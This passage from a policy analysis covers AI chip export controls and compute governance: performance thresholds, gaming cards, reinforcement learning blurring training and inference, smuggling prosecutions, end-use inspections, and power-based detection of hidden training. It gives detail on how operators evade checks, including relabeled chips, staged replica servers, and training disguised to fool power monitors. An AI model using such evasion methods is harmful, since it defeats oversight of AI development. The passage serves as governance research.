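Memory bandwidth thus entered the licensing rules, although as part of a relaxation. As in the tariff, the figure includes memory outside the chip's package, so a maker can't lower it by moving memory elsewhere on the board. Applicants must also report peak power consumption, the amount of memory in the package and link speed, which BIS had dropped as a limit in 2023. The independent laboratory checks TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and the amount of memory in the package, but not power, and it may test a sample from each batch.

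The rule also caps the total TPP of a product exported to China at half the total shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that this would allow Chinese buyers just under one million H200s. Those chips would have about five times the combined TPP of the 1.3 million H20s ordered in 2025.

When it announced the change, the Bureau of Industry and Security quoted Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler as saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology". But the government had changed its view of what China should be allowed to buy, while the H200 was as powerful as before. Tang and Tran write that it remains unclear whether US controls are meant to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or shape the conditions under which it develops. A ceiling of 21,000 could suit one of these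 aims and defeat another, so nobody can say whether it catches the right chips until the government chooses an aim.

### Gaming cards that grow into the limit

A fixed limit also covers more ordinary products as they improve. BIS expected this in 2023, so it exempted chips not made for data centers from the lower limits. But the exemption ends at a TPP of 4,800, and the fastest gaming cards are already above that.

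Nvidia's advertised speeds for these cards assume sparsity, so the TPP figures use half of each:

| Card | Year | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 2022 | 1,321 | 8 | 5,284 |
| RTX 5080 | 2025 | 1,801 | 4 | 3,602 |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 3,352 | 4 | 6,704 |

The RTX 5090 is 27 percent faster than the RTX 4090 by this measure. If the RTX 5080's successors improve at the same rate, the next one will have a TPP of about 4,570 and the one after that about 5,800. A card one step below the top of the range would then be subject to the controls.

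The TPP limit of 4,800 has meanwhile fallen far behind the leading data-center chips, from 30 percent of the H100's TPP to 9 percent of the B300's. Whether it is now too low depends on the government's aim. If a certain amount of computing power is dangerous in itself, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 contributes as much toward that amount as before, and the limit should cover more products as chips improve. If the aim is to keep a lead over China, the limit could rise as American chips improve. In 2022, however, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, rejected the earlier policy of staying only "a couple of generations ahead" in favor of as large a lead as possible, which is a reason to keep the limit low.

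A government could raise the limit automatically by setting it at a fixed share of the TPP of the fastest chip on sale. At 30 percent of the B300's TPP, the limit would be 16,200, just too high to cover the H100, the kind of chip the controls were written for. Automatic increases would keep gaming cards outside the controls, but they would also release chips that can still train large models.

### Clusters spread over many sites

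Limits can become outdated even when they apply to clusters instead of chips. The definition in MIRI's draft treaty already counts chips at several sites as one cluster if they work together. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reviews that definition and finds that inspectors might have trouble enforcing it if an operator divided the work among many small sites that each appeared to be below the limit.

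MIRI therefore proposed also covering any cluster whose chips have more high-bandwidth memory in total than 16 H100s. As with the H20, a limit on speed alone had ignored memory, which affects how large a model a site can work on. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secret training of this kind and require five times as many sites, making it easier to detect. These figures are less certain than measurements of existing chips because they come from a simulation that extrapolates published experiments to larger scales nobody has yet tried.

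The same difficulty affects thresholds for rented computing power. Members of a working group convened by Tang and Tran's institute observed that if a customer could split a sensitive workload among ten clusters, a monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower. Providers would then have to look for patterns across accounts, which would affect the privacy of researchers and startups. Other members replied that a well-chosen threshold could still exempt most customers from monitoring, because ordinary work uses far less computing power than frontier training.

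### How well revised limits can keep up

Defenders of physical limits can accept this history and still argue that the approach works. Governments can combine several measures, and they can revise a limit once they see how makers respond, as BIS did after a year. If a maker weakens a product to stay under the limit, buyers still get a weaker product, as the government intended.

It takes 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. At the Institute for Progress's price of about $12,000 each, those H20s cost about $80,000, compared with about $31,000 for an H100 using Scher and colleagues' figures. A Chinese company that trained on H20s would therefore pay about 2.6 times as much for the same theoretical speed, before counting the extra electricity and space. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem."

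For inference limited by memory, the H20 is 20 percent faster than the H100 and costs less than half as much, so the same output costs about a third as much. Buyers can also make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. The Institute for Progress describes the order for H20s as more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of about 200,000 chips, but that comparison counts chips, and Colossus uses faster ones. In TPP, the order equals roughly 200,000 H100s, about the same as Colossus, which is still a great deal of computing power for a product that passed the limits.

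Combining measures helps only if a chip is covered when it exceeds any one limit. To avoid coverage, a maker then has to keep the chip within every limit, which Nvidia didn't have to do in 2022. An additional limit on memory bandwidth could have caught the H20. But each additional limit can also cover more chips that are of no concern.

Revision is harder to rely on because it takes time and doesn't bring back chips that have already been sold. By the time the government acted against the H20, Chinese companies had about a million of them. Buyers can also prepare for an expected revision. The plan to restrict high-bandwidth memory leaked nearly six months before the restrictions took effect, and Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply. BIS defended the speed of its 2022 rule on similar grounds, saying that a six-month delay would have let Chinese companies stockpile parts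 for supercomputers. This favors limits that an agency can change quickly, although frequent changes make planning harder for companies that follow the rules.

Better data could show which view is closer to the truth. Researchers could add up the TPP and memory bandwidth of the chips sold between the launch of a product designed to pass the thresholds and the revision that catches it. Revision works well enough if these chips add little to what buyers already have, but it comes too late if they make up most of a country's AI capacity. Researchers could also train the same model on large clusters of restricted and permitted chips and compare the time and cost, since theoretical speed was a poor measure of the H20's capability and link speed may have been a poor measure of the H800's.

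Finding out whether the limits cover too much hardware takes separate evidence. CSET classified more than 100 chips under the 2023 limits, and repeating the classification each year would show how many gaming cards the limits had begun to cover. BIS also knows how often it objects when exporters notify it of shipments of such cards. If it almost never objects, the limit is probably too low for them. But the law generally requires BIS to keep licensing information confidential unless releasing it is in the national interest, so outsiders may not be able to check how often it objects.

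## How easily the same hardware changes use

Regulators have to revise physical limits because manufacturers keep designing new chips. A use-based definition creates a different problem, because an owner can bring a chip under the rule, or remove it, by changing what the chip is used for. How often owners do this depends on what the change costs. Some changes require only different software, while others also require new servers, cooling and network equipment.

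### Training and inference on one cluster

To switch a server from training to inference, the operator stops one program and loads another, while the chips, cooling and building stay the same. *ROSE* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from a Hong Kong university and the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that returning chips to serving customers takes tens of seconds, because the server has to reload the model and restart its software.

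The main drawback of switching hardware between training and inference is the interruption. *ModelLess* (2026) notes that training jobs usually save their progress at intervals and tolerate a pause of minutes, whereas a service that answers customers has to be back within seconds. An operator can therefore lend idle inference servers to training jobs and take them back when traffic rises. *Aryl* (2022) tested a scheduler that does this on 64 GPUs and in a simulation based on more than 50,000 real jobs. The scheduler cut the average time jobs waited in the queue by about a third. Large companies now plan for such changes. According to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told analysts that the company was building "a very fungible fleet" for several kinds of training and other uses.

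Switching hardware from inference to training can be harder. Gao and colleagues describe training clusters with very fast internal links and serving clusters that may sit in other data centers, connected at only 10 to 200 gigabits per second. An owner training a large model from scratch on servers bought for inference may first need faster network equipment. Fine-tuning a small model needs only a server or two, so the slow network hardly matters.

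Hardware used for scientific work is also easy to switch to AI. The owner of an H100 that simulates weather only has to change the software, and the chip then does many more operations per second because AI work uses numbers with fewer bits. Supercomputers built for simulation usually already have fast links between chips, so the largest scientific machines are among the easiest to convert.

### Why reinforcement learning blurs the line

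Training by reinforcement learning includes inference. The model runs inference to generate several answers to each task, a program or another model scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to favor the better ones. The updated model then generates the next batch.

Generating answers often takes up most of the time in reinforcement learning. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, cite measurements in which generation took roughly 70 percent, 85 percent and over 90 percent of the time for each training step. In their own measurements, on tasks with shorter answers, it took 49 percent, or 58 percent when the model reasoned at greater length. Companies use the same generation software to serve customers. Gholipour and colleagues still distinguish generation from ordinary serving, because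 the answers become training data and the slowest one can delay the whole step.

The legal category may therefore depend on where a chip's output goes. A chip that solves a math problem for a customer is doing inference, but the same calculation contributes to training if the solution goes to the training software. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues counts any process that optimizes a model's parameters as training, which probably includes generating solutions for that purpose. A rule that refers only to "chips used for training" does not settle whether this generation counts.

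Suppose a company uses 1,000 chips to train a model by reinforcement learning, 300 to adjust the parameters and 700 to generate answers. *RLBoost* (2025) notes that each copy of the model generates its answers independently, so the company could put the 700 chips in another building with a slower network. Those chips would do much the same work as chips running a chatbot service, even though they supplied most of the computing power for a training run.

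Gao and colleagues went further and ran both kinds of work on the same chips. A replayed day of customer traffic used, on average, only 18.9 percent of the computing capacity of eight H800s. Their system keeps a customer-facing model and the model in training loaded on the same GPU, and gives customers priority. In tests with up to 64 serving GPUs, training throughput was 1.3 to 3.3 times that of systems with a fixed number of chips, and customers' response times stayed within their targets. Such a system does not switch chips between uses, so a log that assigned each chip one use per hour would be wrong for every hour.

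*TIDE* (2026) proposes the opposite change, in which GPUs that finish generating early start training while others are still generating. A chip would then change its role within a single training step.

A legislator could count all the operations that contribute to a training run, including generation, instead of classifying each chip. The 1,000 chips would then count toward the same run wherever they were, but an authority would still have to check the operator's records.

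### Chips built mainly for inference

The line between training and inference hardware could become clearer if makers sold different products for each. Mint's *Can Nvidia's dominance survive the sea change under way in AI computing?* reports that Nvidia's customers now care less about training models than about running them (inference), and that its best-selling products are less attractive for inference. But Mint lists faster connections and more high-bandwidth memory among inference's requirements. Both also help with training, so a server improved for inference in these ways might train models better than its predecessor.

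The Groq 3 LPU, an inference chip that Nvidia announced in 2026, differs more from a GPU. According to AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026), it has only 500 megabytes of memory, all on the chip, and reads it at 150 terabytes per second. Training with a standard method takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. That fits in the memory of one H200 but would fill 256 of these chips, before counting intermediate results. A rule could treat such a chip as inference hardware with less risk that its owner will train large models on it.

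### The study of gaming cards

Gaming cards are harder to convert than data-center chips, but far more people can buy them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, examined whether China could stockpile them in IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*. The study appears to date from about 2024, since it urges Congress to approve a budget request for fiscal year 2025 and treats GPT-5 as a future model. It combines simulations with interviews and a review of the technical literature, and follows three scenarios to 2035:

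| Scenario | How Chinese buyers get the cards | IAPS's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, kept small enough not to provoke stricter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking largely succeed and policy on gaming cards stays much the same |
| Massive investment | Very large legal imports with broad market access | Implausible, but useful as an upper bound |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, supplemented by smuggling | The effect of better policy and enforcement |

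IAPS concluded that a well-funded effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years. Better policy and enforcement could reduce that number by a factor of about three. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model with as much computing power as IAPS expected GPT-5 to use. But the effort would not keep pace with the leading developers, and the cards would probably provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips.

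High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-center GPUs. IAPS estimated that data-center GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as these cards in 2025 and five times as fast in 2035. At one tenth of the price and one third of the speed, a gaming card provides 3.3 times as much training per dollar. If the price ratio stayed the same, it would provide twice as much in 2035.

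Specifications suggest that the speed gap between data center chips and gaming cards has widened faster than IAPS expected. The H100 has three times the TPP of the RTX 4090, the top gaming card of its generation, and the B300 has eight times the TPP of the RTX 5090. These figures aren't directly comparable with the IAPS estimates, because TPP is a theoretical speed and the estimates concern actual training, but both show the gap widening. Meanwhile, programmers have learned to use gaming cards more efficiently.

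### What newer experiments with gaming cards show

The best recent test is *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a project at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The researchers trained a language model with about 2 billion parameters from scratch on RTX 5090s, starting with 24 cards and later using 96. The run took 17.6 days and processed 1.4 trillion tokens. They estimated the computing cost at about $6,900, not counting failed runs, data preparation or salaries. The model performed nearly as well as Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba.

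By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the run took about 1.7 × 10^22 operations. The draft treaty would require approval and monitoring for training above 10^22 operations, a threshold that a university team exceeded with gaming cards. The team's 96 cards had a combined TPP equal to about 41 H100s, which also exceeded the treaty's cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents. But 37 cards would have stayed below that limit and could have finished the run in about 25 days at the same efficiency. The treaty would ban training above 10^24 operations, a amount that would take the 96 cards about 20 months at the speed the team reached.

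The team's comparison of the RTX 5090 with the H200 shows why larger models are harder:

| | RTX 5090 | H200 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed for training (trillion operations per second) | 209.5 | 989.5 |
| Memory (GB) | 32 | 141 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 1,800 | 4,800 |
| Links inside the server (GB/s, both directions) | 128 | 900 |
| Maximum power (watts) | 575 | 700 |
| Estimated cost per hour | $0.31 | $4.00 |

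At these speeds, the gaming card uses almost four times as much electricity per operation as the H200, but Luo, Cui and colleagues still put its computing power per dollar at about 2.7 times the H200's. The comparison is skewed toward the gaming card because its hourly cost is the team's own estimate for hardware and electricity over five years, while the H200's is a public rental price. The advantage would disappear if an RTX 5090 cost about $0.85 an hour.

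Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes 128 gigabytes of memory, or at least six RTX 4090s with 24 gigabytes each. Programmers can use fewer cards by keeping most of the data in the server's ordinary memory and copying it to the card when needed. *MegaTrain* (2026) trained models with 14 billion parameters on a single RTX 3090 this way, at about 30 trillion operations per second. *LLMQ* (Schultheis and Alistarh, 2025) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on four RTX 4090s at about half of the cards' theoretical speed.

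Even if a model fits on a few cards, training it from scratch on them may be impractical. The four RTX 4090s processed 3,400 tokens per second. At that rate, they would need 13 years to process the 1.4 trillion tokens in the Tsinghua run. Such a workstation is more useful for fine-tuning an existing model, which requires far less data.

Slow connections between cards matter more as the number of cards grows. In the Tsinghua run, each card performed 238 trillion operations per second in the 24-card cluster but 192 trillion in the 96-card cluster, so four times as many cards did only 3.2 times as much work. None of these studies tested the hundreds of thousands of cards that IAPS considered.

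Within a single server, better software can recover much of the loss. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (Luo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that communication between gaming cards can take about 70 percent of training time under an older method. With RoundPipe, eight RTX 4090s fine-tuned models at least 76 percent as fast as eight A800s running existing software. RoundPipe also made the A800s up to 1.47 times as fast on large models, so the gap would be wider for those models if both servers used it.

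The links between cards also limit inference. In *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), splitting a model across two cards made it only 1.14 to 1.57 times as fast. But a single RTX 5090 running a small model started answering a prompt of about 8,000 tokens in less than half a second, so a business could serve such a model without linking cards.

IAPS cites news reports of Chinese workshops refitting gaming cards with more memory or reshaping them to suit data centers. Nvidia's driver license prohibits using many of these cards in data centers, and buyers who ignore it may lose technical support and warranty cover. Luo, Cui and colleagues say license restrictions are why RTX 5090s are not widely available for public rental. The license has less effect on buyers who run their own clusters and can do without Nvidia's support.

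### Cryptocurrency mining and AI

Some cryptocurrency miners use GPUs, and others use chips that can only mine. Both kinds of hardware earn coins by repeating a simple calculation, called a hash, until a result meets a target. GPUs can also do many other things, so miners can convert them to AI much as they could gaming cards. The surrounding equipment may need more work, because miners can save money by attaching the cards to cheap computers with little memory and slow connections. Mining works on these computers because the cards exchange very little data, but they would limit AI work.

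A single-purpose mining chip has circuits for one kind of hash, so no software can make it train a language model. An owner who switches from mining to AI can reuse the building and the power supply, which may be valuable where new electricity connections take years, but has to buy new chips and probably better cooling and networking. Suppose a 30-megawatt mining site has air-cooled racks that draw less than 20 kilowatts each. The Senate's moratorium bill wouldn't cover the site until the owner installed liquid cooling for AI servers, and would then cover it even if no model had run there yet.

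### When a use-based definition is stable

A use-based definition is stable only when the hardware is hard to switch to another use. A rule can safely exempt single-purpose mining chips because nobody can convert them. An exemption for "inference chips" is unstable if it includes H100s, because their owners can start using them for training within minutes.

The cost of changing use also has to exceed what the owner gains from it. Suppose a government taxes training chips at $7,500 each and exempts inference chips. An owner who needs only new software to switch can register chips for inference, train on them later and save nearly $7,500 per chip. If training required $10,000 of new network equipment per chip, the tax saving would not cover the conversion. The owner might still convert the chips if training was valuable enough, so the rule would deter ordinary businesses more reliably than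 a developer racing to build a leading model.

### Whether makers could fix a chip's use

Chipmakers could make conversion harder by limiting what their chips can do. Nvidia already does this with gaming cards, though apparently to protect its more expensive products rather than to help regulators. According to Luo, Cui and colleagues, Nvidia's software blocks two kinds of direct data transfer that would speed up communication between RTX 5090s. The team lifted both restrictions, and in a server with eight cards, lifting one of them nearly doubled the rate at which the cards could combine their results. Their figures are for cards that still have another limit, which halves the speed of the AI circuits in the mode normally used for training.

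A software limit is therefore weak against a skilled team, while one built into the silicon should be harder to remove. IAPS recommends that GPU makers explore technical ways to separate gaming cards more clearly from data-center GPUs. It expects them to have a commercial incentive to do so, but warns that the incentive could reverse if gaming cards became their only way to sell to Chinese AI companies.

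Article VII of the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website would let inspectors restrict how chips operate in monitored facilities. The restrictions could apply to links, speed, memory bandwidth or number formats, and each would affect some lawful users.

Slower links would hinder training large models from scratch more than they would hinder reinforcement learning, where most of the work can run on separate servers. Gao and colleagues sent updated models between clusters in under 20 seconds over a connection of only 20 gigabits per second. Slower links could hurt climate researchers, whose simulations exchange data between many chips, more than a company that trains by reinforcement learning.

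A limit on arithmetic speed would slow training more than it would slow a chatbot that serves one user at a time, because the chatbot's speed depends mainly on memory bandwidth. But lawful inference increasingly involves AI agents, which read long documents and the output of other programs. The text that agents read made up 77 to 86 percent of all tokens in the tasks that Gao and colleagues measured, and processing it depends heavily on arithmetic speed. A limit low enough to prevent training could therefore make these agents slow and expensive.

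Restricting number formats could separate scientific work from AI more cleanly. An H100 that could only use 64-bit numbers would run a weather service's simulations at full speed, but would run AI at about 7 percent of its usual speed, so a developer would need 15 of them to replace one ordinary H100. The restriction would also slow a weather service that wanted to forecast with an AI model.

A permanent limit would also stop owners with good reasons from changing how they use their hardware. A hospital that bought inference-only servers couldn't later fine-tune a model on its own records, and a university couldn't train small models on the cards that made the Tsinghua project affordable. A limit that an authority could unlock would help these users, but the authority would have to decide who may unlock it and protect the mechanism against tampering. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*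 (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists enforcing restrictions on computing use as an unsolved problem, and warns that hardware mechanisms for monitoring could let authorities unreasonably surveil people who use their chips for legitimate purposes.

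## Whether declared use can be checked

Unless makers can permanently limit what a chip can be used for, a use-based rule depends on what sellers, buyers and operators declare. Some of them will lie, and the effect of a lie depends on whether it is about the product, the buyer or the workload.

### Which lies defeat which definitions

A smuggler can lie about the product by describing an H100 as an ordinary computer part. He can also describe the chip correctly but give a false buyer or destination. An owner can lie about the workload, for example by declaring weather simulation while training a language model.

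| False statement about | Definitions and rules it defeats | How an official could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The product | Physical definitions and design-purpose tests | Open the box and test the chip |
| The buyer or destination | Rules based on identity or location, including export bans on physically defined chips | Visit the site, trace ownership and payments |
| The workload | Use-based definitions | Inspect records or measure what the chip is doing |

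Physical definitions are exposed to lies about the product and about the buyer. A false label doesn't change a chip's total processing performance, so a laboratory test can identify the chip, but only if customs opens the box. A false buyer doesn't change whether the chip is covered, but it defeats an export ban because the ban depends on who receives the chip. A domestic registry is less exposed, since it would cover every chip above its limit regardless of who owned it.

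Under a use-based rule, people can usually lie about the workload as well as about the chip and the customer. Someone could evade the November 2026 rule on remote access by lying about any one of the chip, the customer's headquarters, or whether the chip is used for a recommender system.

### What documents and visits can establish

The usual document is an end-user statement, in which the buyer names the final user, the place and the intended use, and often promises not to pass the goods on. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025) advises companies to consider requesting these statements for export-controlled AI technology and to identify the end user even when the buyer is in the United States. A signed statement records only what the buyer claimed, though it helps an honest seller show that it asked and a prosecutor show that the buyer lied.

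A seller can test a declared use by checking who owns the customer, who pays, and whether the customer's business could plausibly use the order. Under the November 2026 rule, sellers are expected to obtain much of this information from data centers. These checks work best on a new company with no customers that orders 1,000 servers, and less well on an established company that resells part of a plausible order.

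A customer refused by one cloud provider can also spread its computing across several others. Ansari describes a proposal by the researchers Egan and Heim for each provider to count a customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a regulatory limit, without seeing the customer's data or code. That would make the check less intrusive, but someone would still have to add up the providers' counts.

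Government officers can visit the buyer in what BIS calls end-use checks. These are either pre-license checks, made before BIS decides on an application, or post-shipment verifications, made after delivery. A visit after delivery can show that servers are missing, but if they are present, it shows little about what they computed last month or who used them over the internet.

### Two prosecuted cases

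In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

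According to the indictment, the defendants and executives at the Southeast Asian company prepared false records showing that company as the end user, and a logistics firm repackaged the servers in unmarked boxes before sending them on. The defendants then allegedly staged thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's compliance team, and some of the replicas were used again for a Commerce Department inspection.

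One defendant, the broker Ting-Wei Sun, has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the charges against him and the third defendant remain allegations. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

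The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes the other case, in which Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified shipping papers to misclassify the goods and conceal who would receive them.

Prosecutors also charged a New York company owner, Fanyue Gong, in connection with the scheme. According to the complaint, his associates obtained Nvidia GPUs by saying the GPUs were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no license. Workers in US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts.

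A physical definition would have classified the hardware correctly in both cases. In the Super Micro case, the false records concerned where the servers were going, so nobody needed to dispute their TPP. In the Houston case, an official could have shown that the export papers were wrong by testing one of the relabeled chips in a laboratory. The weakness was in enforcement, which required someone to inspect the hardware and then find out where it went.

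Both cases also show that a check can fail if the people being checked set it up. An inspector who counts boxes, or reads serial numbers from stickers, may be counting replicas. Turning on a random sample and reading the serial numbers electronically would have exposed servers that didn't work, but it wouldn't reveal that a customer in another country had rented a working one.

Neither case depended on a false claim about workload, because the prosecutors had to show that restricted chips went to China without a license, not what the chips would compute there. The cases are therefore good evidence that people lie about products and buyers when billions of dollars are at stake, but only indirect evidence about declarations of use. Lying about a workload may be more tempting, because it requires no warehouse, labels or replicas.

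### How many visits inspectors can make

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officers carry out post-shipment verifications on less than 1 percent of the items exported each year to China and Hong Kong. The chance of catching a chip smuggler may be different, because the figure covers goods of all kinds and BIS can concentrate on suspicious shipments. The figure also omits goods whose papers show another destination, as the papers in the Super Micro case did.

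BIS has only 11 export control officers in foreign regions, according to the Export Controls Enforcement Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025. They made more than 1,400 end-use checks in 60 countries in fiscal year 2024, or about 127 each, which is roughly one every two working days, including travel. BIS processed more than 45,000 license applications in 2024, so it made about three checks for every hundred applications.

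Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) reports that the head of BIS requested money to raise the number of officers abroad to 30. At the same rate, 30 officers could make about 3,800 checks a year. But Congress's audit office found that BIS had not made a long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown a lot, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies* (June 2025).

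A visit can also take a long time to produce a result. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the Commerce Department began investigating the Singapore company Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged a possible diversion of chips. BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025. When the US government later announced a criminal investigation, it had not charged Megaspeed.

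Severe penalties can partly make up for few inspections. Hao Global faces a fine of up to twice its gross gain. A company that keeps the gain and pays the maximum fine when caught still profits from smuggling on average if its chance of being caught is below 50 percent. Prison is a further deterrent for the people involved, and Hsu faced up to ten years. But prosecutors first have to find and prove the lie, which would be harder for a workload that left no trace.

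### Measuring what a chip is doing

Different computations draw power in different patterns, so power use can indicate what hardware is running. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy in data centers whose operators cooperated. He noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such software against operators who disguised their work. Four studies have since done so, one of them only in simulation.

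Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made the most direct measurement by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Their software separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even on models that were new to it. An inspector would own the probe, so the operator couldn't simply report false readings.

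*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes software that distinguishes training from other work using telemetry, the readings of power, temperature and memory use that Nvidia GPUs already produce. Rahman and Tajdari collected one set of readings per second from 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop card to the B200. The software was 98.2 percent accurate, missing 1.1 percent of the training and wrongly flagging 3.06 percent of the other work.

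This method takes almost no resources to run and transfers well between chips. Software trained on eight of the nine GPU types classified undisguised work on the remaining type with at least 99.4 percent accuracy. But the readings pass through software the operator may control, and Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold against a dishonest owner only if the hardware protects the readings from tampering.

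A later study, Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), used 23.4 hours of current traces to test a monitor on an H200 GPU. The monitor first recorded the GPU's current while it did the work its operator had declared, then looked for anything that differed from that recording. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in the test, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

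A good result on one chip doesn't yet make a usable system for a data center. One alarm in 8.8 hours would be tolerable for a single chip, but at that rate a data center monitoring 1,000 chips separately would get about 114 alarms an hour. This estimate is rough because it rests on a single alarm, and an inspector could act only when many chips raised an alarm together.

An authority might prefer to put one meter on the power supply of a whole facility. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested this idea on modeled power use, because the researchers had no suitable measurements from a real data center. In five-minute observations, their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of observations. A single meter is easier to install and protect than a probe on every chip, but the evidence for it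 is weaker.

All four studies tested disguised training. In Rahman and Tajdari's hardest test, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent, although it stayed above 99 percent when several GPUs trained together. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, detection fell to between 48 and 88 percent, but an added rule raised it to at least 98 percent. Kimpson's monitor flagged at least 99.9 percent of disguised training, but the study didn't test an operator who adapted to the monitor. In the modeled data centers, the strongest disguise hid training in 73 percent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter caught 87 percent of those runs.

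Disguise can also require much more time or computing power. Gargiulo and Kulp found that it reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent, so a 30-day run would take 42 to 98 days. Kimpson and colleagues found that the most effective disguises required 93 to 267 percent more computing power to reach the same result, though they measured this on a very small model.

The slowdown from disguising training, like the cost of converting hardware, would deter a business more than a government racing to build a leading model. Under a $7,500 tax on training chips, an owner who disguises training on a $30,000 chip saves a quarter of the chip's price but loses at least 28 percent of its training speed, so paying the tax is probably cheaper. A government that believes its security depends on the model may accept a run that takes three times as long, so the same measurement could be enough for a tax but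 not for a treaty.

### When most alarms are false

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if breaches are rare. In a hypothetical example, an authority monitors 10,000 clusters, 1 percent of which are in breach, with a detector that misclassifies 2 percent of compliant clusters and 2 percent of those in breach. It correctly flags 98 of the 100 clusters in breach and wrongly flags 198 of the 9,900 that comply, so only about a third of its 296 alarms are true.

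The general formula for the share of alarms that are true is:

*b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

Here *b* is the share of clusters in breach, *d* is the chance of detecting a breach, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm at a cluster that complies. The table applies it to other cases, again for 10,000 clusters:

| Case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
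| 1% in breach, 2% error each way | 98 | 198 | 33% |
| 0.1% in breach, 2% error each way | 10 | 200 | 5% |
| 1% in breach, disguise cuts detection to 50% | 50 | 198 | 20% |
| 1% in breach, Rahman and Tajdari's error rates | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1% in breach, 87% detection and 0.1% false alarms | 87 | 10 | 90% |

The last row uses the rates that Kimpson and colleagues obtained, or aimed for, when they combined a day of observations of the best-disguised runs. At these rates, checks detect fewer breaches than in the first row but raise a twentieth as many false alarms. When most owners comply, reducing false alarms improves the quality of the evidence far more than catching the last few breaches. Watching for longer before raising an alarm can reduce false alarms, and large training runs last long enough to allow it. But the rates come from a model, and real data centers may produce more false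 alarms.

An authority shouldn't punish an owner based on one alarm alone, since in the first case two out of three flagged owners would be innocent. It can still use the alarms to choose which clusters to inspect. Inspectors would expect to find about three breaches if they visited 296 clusters at random, but up to 98 if they visited the 296 with alarms.

A second check would help most if it failed for different reasons than the first. If it had the same error rates as the first check and its errors were independent, it would confirm 96 of the true alarms and only four of the false ones. But if a climate simulation's power use resembles that of training, a second power meter will probably give the same false alarm. Inspectors would do better to compare the alarm with job logs, network records and interviews with staff.

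The number of alarms also depends on how often the authority tests each cluster. If it tested every month and the same proportions held, it would get about 3,550 alarms a year. That is two and a half times the number of end-use checks BIS made in fiscal year 2024, and inspecting a cluster's workload would probably take longer than looking for a server in a warehouse. An authority with few inspectors would have to test less often, raise the threshold for an alarm or resolve most alarms by asking the operator for records.

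An inconclusive check can harm innocent owners too. According to the bill on export control officers, failed or inconclusive end-use checks can lead BIS to put people on watch lists by mistake or deny them export privileges. A rule that relied on measured workloads would need to let owners challenge an alarm before they faced these consequences.

### From one chip to a working data center

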